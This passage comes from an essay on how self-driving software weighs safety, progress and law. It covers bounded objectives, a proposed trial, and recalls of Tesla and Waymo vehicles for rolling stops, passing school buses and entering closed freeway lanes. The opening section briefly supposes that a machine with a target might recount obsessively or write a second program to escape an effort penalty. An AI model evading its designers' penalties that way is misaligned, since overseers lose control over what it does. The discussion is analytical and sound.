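Bounded objectives also appeal more broadly in AI safety. A machine rewarded for every paperclip always has a reason to make more, whatever else it uses up, while one with a target of 100 gains nothing from making the 101st. If the machine has several targets and the penalty for missing each is the square of the shortfall, it also has a reason to divide its effort. Closing the first half of a gap removes three-quarters of the penalty, so the machine soon gains more by turning to whichever objective is furthest from its target.

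Muraven (2017), in *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation*, reaches a similar conclusion from psychology. He argues that people rarely pursue one goal without end because their goals conflict and holding back the others is tiring. He proposes building both the conflict and the fatigue into machines. The longer a machine suppressed its other goals, the weaker the suppression would become, even if it was making good progress on its current goal. This proposal also comes without an experiment, and fatigue in a car would need careful limits so that the car kept watching the road.

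A machine with a target can still have reason to behave in extreme ways. If it must have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, it can always become slightly more certain that it has succeeded by counting them again or building a stronger wall around them. The designer could penalise effort, but the machine might then write a second program without that penalty and have it do the work. Defenders of bounded objectives can answer that the second program's side effects would count against the machine's other targets, but this holds only if the designer has included a target for whatever the program damages.

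The cars that drive empty show the same gap, because their three scores were already bounded, with a best possible value of zero. A car with perfect bodywork and a full battery could be just as useless. Bounding objectives limits how hard a machine pursues them, but it cannot add an objective that the designer left out.

### What a fair trial would involve

The claim most worth testing is that learning from damage prepares a car for objects it has never met. A trial could train three cars in the same simulator, with the same sensors and amount of driving. One would use Schmalzried's damage scores and another an ordinary weighted sum. The third would use squared penalties for delay, collisions and discomfort but wouldn't monitor its own condition, to separate the effect of squaring from the effect of self-monitoring. All three would need the same penalty for hitting people, and each team should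 have the same amount of time to tune its weights.

The test should then include objects the cars did not encounter in training, such as a mattress, an empty cardboard box and a box full of bricks, as well as balls with and without children behind them. If the damage-based car swerves less for the empty box and hits the bricks or the child no more often, the extra sensors that Schmalzried's idea requires are justified. The trial should also start some cars with a nearly flat battery or a dented door and check that they drive just as carefully around people.

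The researchers would have to report completed trips, delays and injuries to people outside the car separately from damage to the car, over enough runs to tell whether differences between the designs are due to luck. They should also remove the credits, the premium and the special penalty for people one at a time. If the car becomes useless or dangerous without these hand-set numbers, then the numbers produce the behavior that the proposal attributes to homeostasis.

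## Trade-offs on public roads: Tesla's rolling stops and Waymo's freeway ban

Designers of the driving software already used on public roads had to decide how to weigh safety, reaching the destination, comfort and obeying the law against one another. The companies do not publish their reward functions, so outsiders mostly learn about these decisions from recalls, citations and crash statistics.

Waymo has explained more about its training than most companies have. In December 2025, it described three programs that share one large AI model. The Driver proposes paths for the car, the Simulator produces traffic that reacts to it, and the Critic grades the driving. Each starts as a "teacher" model that is too big to run in a car or to simulate hundreds of millions of miles, so Waymo trains a smaller "student" model to imitate it.

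Training runs in two loops. The inner loop is the reward-based training in simulation mentioned earlier. The outer loop starts from real driving:

1. The Critic flags poor driving in the fleet's logs.
2. Waymo generates better ways of handling those moments and trains the Driver on them.
3. The new Driver faces tests in the Simulator, and the Critic checks that the fix works.
4. Waymo releases the software once its safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

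In August 2026, Waymo said it simulates traffic that reacts to its driving system, because cars in replayed recordings ignore what the system does. The company also described a separate validation layer in the car, which checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and blocks any that fail.

Neither account gives the reward's terms, weights or discount factor, so nobody outside Waymo can calculate its indifference point or even tell whether the reward is a weighted sum.

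One visible weakness in Waymo's published design is that the Driver and the Critic come from the same underlying model. Waymo says a good Critic keeps the Driver from "grading its own homework", but if the model doesn't recognise a row of cones as a lane closure, the Critic may miss the Driver's mistake. Waymo doesn't say how often the two fail together.

### One mistake, several possible causes

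When a car breaks a traffic rule, it may have misread the scene, or read it correctly and given the rule too little priority. Its designers may also have programmed no rule for the situation, or deliberately programmed the car to behave that way.

A hypothetical example shows why a bystander can't tell whether a car misread the road or has bad priorities. A car on a freeway is approaching a hazard, and cones close the adjacent lane. Staying in its lane has an expected penalty of 10. The expected penalty for moving over is the penalty for entering a closed lane multiplied by the car's estimated probability that the lane is closed.

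| Car's fault | Estimated probability of closure | Penalty for a closed lane | Expected penalty for moving over | The same if the car were certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads the cones | 5% | 100 | 5 | 100 |
| Has the wrong priorities | 90% | 8 | 7.2 | 8 |

Both cars enter the closed lane, because 5 and 7.2 are less than 10. Engineers can distinguish the two cases by rerunning the scene in simulation and telling the software the lane is certainly closed. The car that misread the cones then stays out, while the car with the wrong priorities still enters.

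This test requires the car's recorded estimates and the scores of the paths it rejected. If the designers had no rule for closed lanes, the log would contain no penalty for entering one. A deliberate choice should appear in the settings or design documents.

### Tesla's rolling stops

In Tesla's case the company itself described the setting. Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving, which steers, accelerates and brakes while a person supervises and remains responsible. From October 2020, a test version could roll through some stop signs. Tesla listed the conditions in a recall report in January 2022 to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator. All of them had to hold:

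- The owner had chosen a driving profile that allowed rolling stops.
- Every road into the junction had a stop sign.
- The car was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
- The car detected no relevant moving vehicles near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there either.
- It had a good enough view.
- Every road into the junction had a detected speed limit of 30 mph or less.

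If any condition failed, the car came to a full stop.

These are roughly the conditions under which many human drivers roll through a stop sign. Tesla traded strict obedience to the law for a slightly faster, smoother ride, and tried to limit this to junctions where it thought the risk was low. The added danger was probably small, since a car at that speed needs less than a metre to stop once it brakes at 4 m/s². But the car could roll through because it had failed to detect a pedestrian. A full stop gives the car more time to detect the pedestrian and gives the pedestrian more time to notice the car.

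A single utility function can easily include a penalty for not stopping that disappears under seven conditions, so the recall is not evidence that a single objective fails. The dispute was over whether a company may choose that penalty when the law requires every car to stop. After two meetings with NHTSA, Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 vehicles and disable the feature through a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries related to the feature.

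In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 vehicles, partly because the system could still enter junctions with stop signs without fully stopping. It could also go straight from a turn-only lane. This time Tesla did not describe a setting that permitted the behaviour, so the second recall doesn't show that anyone intended it.

### Profiles for impatient owners

Tesla kept the driving profiles. In 2021, owners could choose Chill, Average or Assertive, and the description of Assertive included rolling stops, shorter following distances and more frequent lane changes. In October 2025, Tesla introduced Mad Max, a profile with higher speeds and more lane changes than the existing Hurry profile. Tesla also offered a slower profile called Sloth.

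The profiles resemble Gigaflow's adjustable weights, but the resemblance could be superficial. A profile might change the weights in a reward, or it might only change a target speed after a neural network has produced its output.

However it works, a profile lets the owner choose part of the trade-off. The owner saves time, while the driver in front and the cyclist alongside bear some of the extra risk with no say in the choice. For a similar reason, Surmann and colleagues did not let passengers change the collision penalty in their personalised system. That protection is only partial, because a following-distance setting also affects the likelihood of a collision.

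In October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self-Driving, covering about 2.9 million vehicles. It started with 58 reports, including 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. Some cars had driven through red lights, and others had entered oncoming lanes. By December 2025, the agency had counted about 80 violations and asked Tesla for detailed data. It can close the evaluation or upgrade it to an engineering analysis before seeking a recall.

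The complaints suggest more than one cause. Some owners said the car's display showed the wrong state for the traffic light, which suggests a perception error. Others said the car stopped at a red light and then set off before it changed. The car may have responded to a light meant for another lane, or detected the right light and gone anyway. Logs of the light's detected colour and the car's chosen path would help to show which happened. NHTSA also asked Tesla about the Mad Max profile in October 2025, but the request doesn't show that the profile caused any violation.

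### Waymo and the school buses

When children get on or off a US school bus, the driver switches on flashing red lights and extends a stop sign, and other traffic must wait. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on while the sign was still out.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, contains Waymo's explanation of the fault. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August 2025, it released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. When a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could now determine that the car was in the bus's way and move it to clear the road.

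This is the closest Waymo case to Tesla's rolling stop, because a deliberate feature produced the illegal act. But Waymo wanted its cars to let buses through, and nothing in the filing suggests that it wanted them to pass a stop sign. The feature had caused no such trouble before the August release, so the new predictions triggered the fault, but only because the software let "don't block the bus" override "stay stopped for the bus". The remedy removed that priority. In a rulebook, engineers would do the same by ranking the school bus rule above the rule against obstruction.

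The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a school bus's extended stop arm. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November. On 2 December, its Safety Board decided to issue a recall after reviewing, among other things, how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

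The human rate helps show how much danger the fault added, but a safety board can use it to excuse almost anything that people also do badly. When it announced the recall, Waymo also cited its record of twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). That figure covers pedestrians in general, so it doesn't measure how safely the cars behave around stopped school buses, a situation that makes up a tiny part of their driving.

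The recall may not have worked. Chen's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reported on 9 November 2026 that the regulator was examining its effectiveness. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the query covers nearly 3,000 vehicles and that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

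If the remedy did remove the wrong priority, the later cases must have another cause. The cars may have failed to detect the flashing lights, or detected them too late to stop. Investigators could check whether each car had detected the lights and, if so, why its software still ranked a path past the bus highest. They also need to know how many stopped school buses the fleet met before and after the update. Waymo's fleet has grown, so violations could increase even if each encounter became safer.

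### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected floodwater that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles that might do the same on faster roads.

The car evidently detected the water, so the fault lay at least partly in its response. It slowed down, which was the middle option between stopping and carrying on. The middle option was a sensible compromise at the earlier left turn, but a car that enters deep water slowly can still lose control. A designer who shapes a penalty so that the car favours compromises has to make sure that it doesn't compromise when it meets a flood.

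Waymo didn't disclose in its filing whether the software gave flooding too small a penalty, underestimated the depth or lacked a rule for stopping. As an interim remedy, the company restricted where and when its cars could drive in bad weather, which limits the danger but doesn't correct the decision the car made.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. The following spring, its cars started driving into closed lanes. The sequence below draws on NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers Waymo's first freeway recall, and on three accounts of the November events: Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), and Wilkins's *Waymo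 Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars pass ramp-closure signs and enter planned construction zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving. |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricts freeway driving again the next day. |
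| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles. |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software. Freeway driving starts again on 25 June. |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents occur. |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. |
| 6 November | Waymo updates its software to reduce the problem. A car tries to pass police who are holding back traffic on Interstate 280. |
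| 9 November | Three more cars enter freeway lanes closed with cones. |
| 11 November | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) bars driverless Waymos from the state's freeways. |
| 17 November | The restriction becomes public, and reports follow that Waymo has paused freeway rides nationwide. |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, which it announces the next day. |

Waymo says the cars in the April incidents did not recognise the closure signs, which suggests a perception fault. For May, it says the cars wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. These are the two faults in the invented example, and Waymo doesn't say in the filing how many of the seven cars had each.

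The June update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. Making these changes together was a sensible way to fix a dangerous fault quickly, but outsiders could not have told which one had worked even if the incidents had stopped. New incidents began about three months after freeway driving resumed.

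For the autumn incidents, Wilkins quotes "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes and links the phrase to the federal recall notice. That wording puts more emphasis on perception than the June explanation did. But a car could fail to avoid a closed lane for almost any reason, so the wording doesn't rule out bad priorities.

The validation layer should have caught these paths, since Waymo says it checks for violations of traffic law. It may have also missed the closures, had no suitable rule, or allowed an exception to avoid something worse. Waymo should be able to tell which from the layer's log. If the layer relied on the same mistaken picture of the road as the Driver, adding more rules would not help.

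### A police roadblock and a hidden officer

Police sometimes slow all the traffic on a freeway by driving across the lanes ahead of it, which is called a traffic break. In the Interstate 280 incident, the Waymo car tried to overtake during a traffic break and, as Rivers describes, moved briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

A planner that rewards progress would favour overtaking a line of slow cars when there is open space beside it. The car would also behave this way if its software did not recognise the patrol cars, or recognised them but had no rule for a traffic break. The video doesn't show which explanation is correct, so investigators would need to see how the car classified the patrol cars and whether it assigned any penalty to passing them.

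One of the recalls announced on 20 November concerned police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. According to Claims Journal, the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer.

This would fit a gap in the car's memory. A person who has just been told to wait keeps waiting when a lorry hides the officer, but a policy that reacts only to the current scene has no record of the order. Confirming this explanation would require checking the log to see whether the software still stored the order when the car moved off. Waymo completed its fix for this problem on 6 November.

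### California's restriction

The DMV's restriction covered two of Waymo's permits, one for commercial deployment and one for driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). A spokesperson called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered zones with construction workers and equipment. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions and described the episodes as largely isolated.

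Each of these statements can be true. A car may pass through many construction zones before it hits anyone, but workers on foot have little protection if it does. The regulator could act without determining how much reward Waymo's software gives for progress, because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones after a recall.

The nationwide pause affects the five areas where Waymo offered freeway rides: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo still drives on other streets and tests on freeways with a specialist at the wheel. The California DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before freeway service returns in the state. Potter reports that it has set no timetable.

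Both November recalls cover 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire driverless fleet. As of 30 November, Waymo had not finished a remedy for closed freeway lanes and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

A ban is a hard limit, so no saving in time can outweigh it. It doesn't necessarily reduce the total risk, because some of the blocked trips will now use city streets, and freeways in the United States have fewer deaths per mile on average than other roads. But the ban does remove a danger to construction workers, who get nothing from a passenger's faster ride.

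### Cars that stop too readily

Waymo's cars also cause problems when they stop. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that collected hundreds of incidents from police reports, complaints, lawsuits and videos. San Francisco officials said police often had to help with stalled robotaxis. City leaders in Austin said Waymo cars had obstructed emergency crews, including during the response to a mass shooting in March 2026. Waymo told CNN that such incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

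During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars froze in the street. The company explained that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The blackout produced a surge of requests. If 20 staff each needed a minute per request and 600 cars asked at once, the last car would wait half an hour. (These figures are invented.)

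The cause in this case was an operating procedure that made sense for one car but failed when a whole fleet used it at once. Changing the driving reward would not have provided more staff. Average arrival reliability would also hide the problem, because a fleet can complete nearly all its trips in a year and still block a city's streets on the one evening when the traffic lights fail.

Waymo's feature for moving out of the way of buses was meant to reduce this kind of obstruction, but it led cars to pass stopped school buses. A designer who raises the penalty for blocking others has to check that cars don't start moving when they should wait. To judge the balance, outsiders would need both error rates for each software version, such as obstructions per thousand trips and wrongful departures per thousand required stops.

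Regulators have begun to add outside limits. Driverless cars can now get citations (ABC7 News, *Driverless cars can now get citations*, 2026), and local officials in California can electronically fence cars out of an area during an emergency. A fence can keep robotaxis away from a shooting even if their software would not have recognised what was happening. But it works only once an official has set it up, and it may do little for emergency crews already stuck behind a stalled car.

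### Injuries from hard braking

A car can also be too quick to brake. Transdev, which employs test drivers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025 in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, mostly from hard braking. One driver could not work for more than 150 days. Mogg (2026) says in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* that the car braked for no clear reason in at least two other cases. Test drivers at Zoox, another robotaxi company, described sudden stops for debris that wasn't there.

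These false alarms look like perception errors, but the objective determines how many of them lead to braking. Suppose a planner brakes hard when

probability that the obstacle is real × collision penalty > braking penalty

With penalties of 10,000 for a collision and 20 for hard braking, the car brakes if the probability of a collision exceeds 0.2%. If the designer raises the collision penalty to 100,000, the threshold falls to 0.02%, and the car brakes for many more obstacles that don't exist. The very large crash penalties that the audit recommends therefore need accurate perception and a realistic penalty for injuries inside the car.

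The injury reports can't show whether Waymo or Zoox set such a threshold badly. Some of Zoox's stops happened because an internal fault shut down the self-driving system, not because it weighed a collision against a jolt. Investigators would need the raw sensor data, the estimated probability of an obstacle and any fault messages to identify the cause of each stop. Eleven injuries are also hard to interpret without knowing how many miles these drivers covered.

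### How the crash record compares with human drivers

Waymo responds to criticism mainly by citing its crash record. According to company figures reported by Potter, its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance.

Waymo's researchers Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues describe the method in a 2025 paper on the first 56.7 million driverless miles. They count crashes regardless of who was at fault. They compare these with police-reported crashes on surface streets in the same cities, adjusting the human rate for the areas where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human rate for injury crashes to account for unreported ones.

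That last correction accounts for only part of the difference. If a third of human injury crashes go unreported, police records include about 67 of every 100 crashes in the corrected figure. Waymo's 18 would still be 73% fewer than 67.

Deaths are much harder to compare. Human driving in the United States results in about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so at that rate 200 million miles would result in about 2.4. A difference of one or two deaths could easily be due to chance. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that robotaxi fleets haven't driven far enough to support claims about fatalities.

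The result also depends on which human drivers are used for comparison. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars without automatic emergency braking. Beating that average is good for road safety, but a sober driver in a new car would be a stricter comparison. The 2025 paper covers only surface streets, not freeways. Although the crash reports behind it are public, Waymo's own staff did the analysis.

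A model of a single careful driver, such as Waymo's Reference Driver, can help assess individual crashes. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and two federal agencies opened investigations. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that its model predicted an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The comparison covers only what happened after the child appeared. A careful person might already have been driving more slowly near a school, so investigators also need to know how the car's software set its speed and what probability it assigned to a child being hidden from view.

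The crash figures are good evidence that Waymo's cars avoid injuries well on city streets, but they don't show why. The cause could be the reward, the sensors, the validation layer or fast reactions. The figures also leave out most of the incidents in this section. The 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November caused no collisions, so they don't raise the crash rate, and neither does a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies autonomous vehicles, told CNN that robotaxis were replacing one set of transport problems with another. Lawmakers in Arizona proposed making companies report near misses, which would have provided some of the missing data, but their bill failed.
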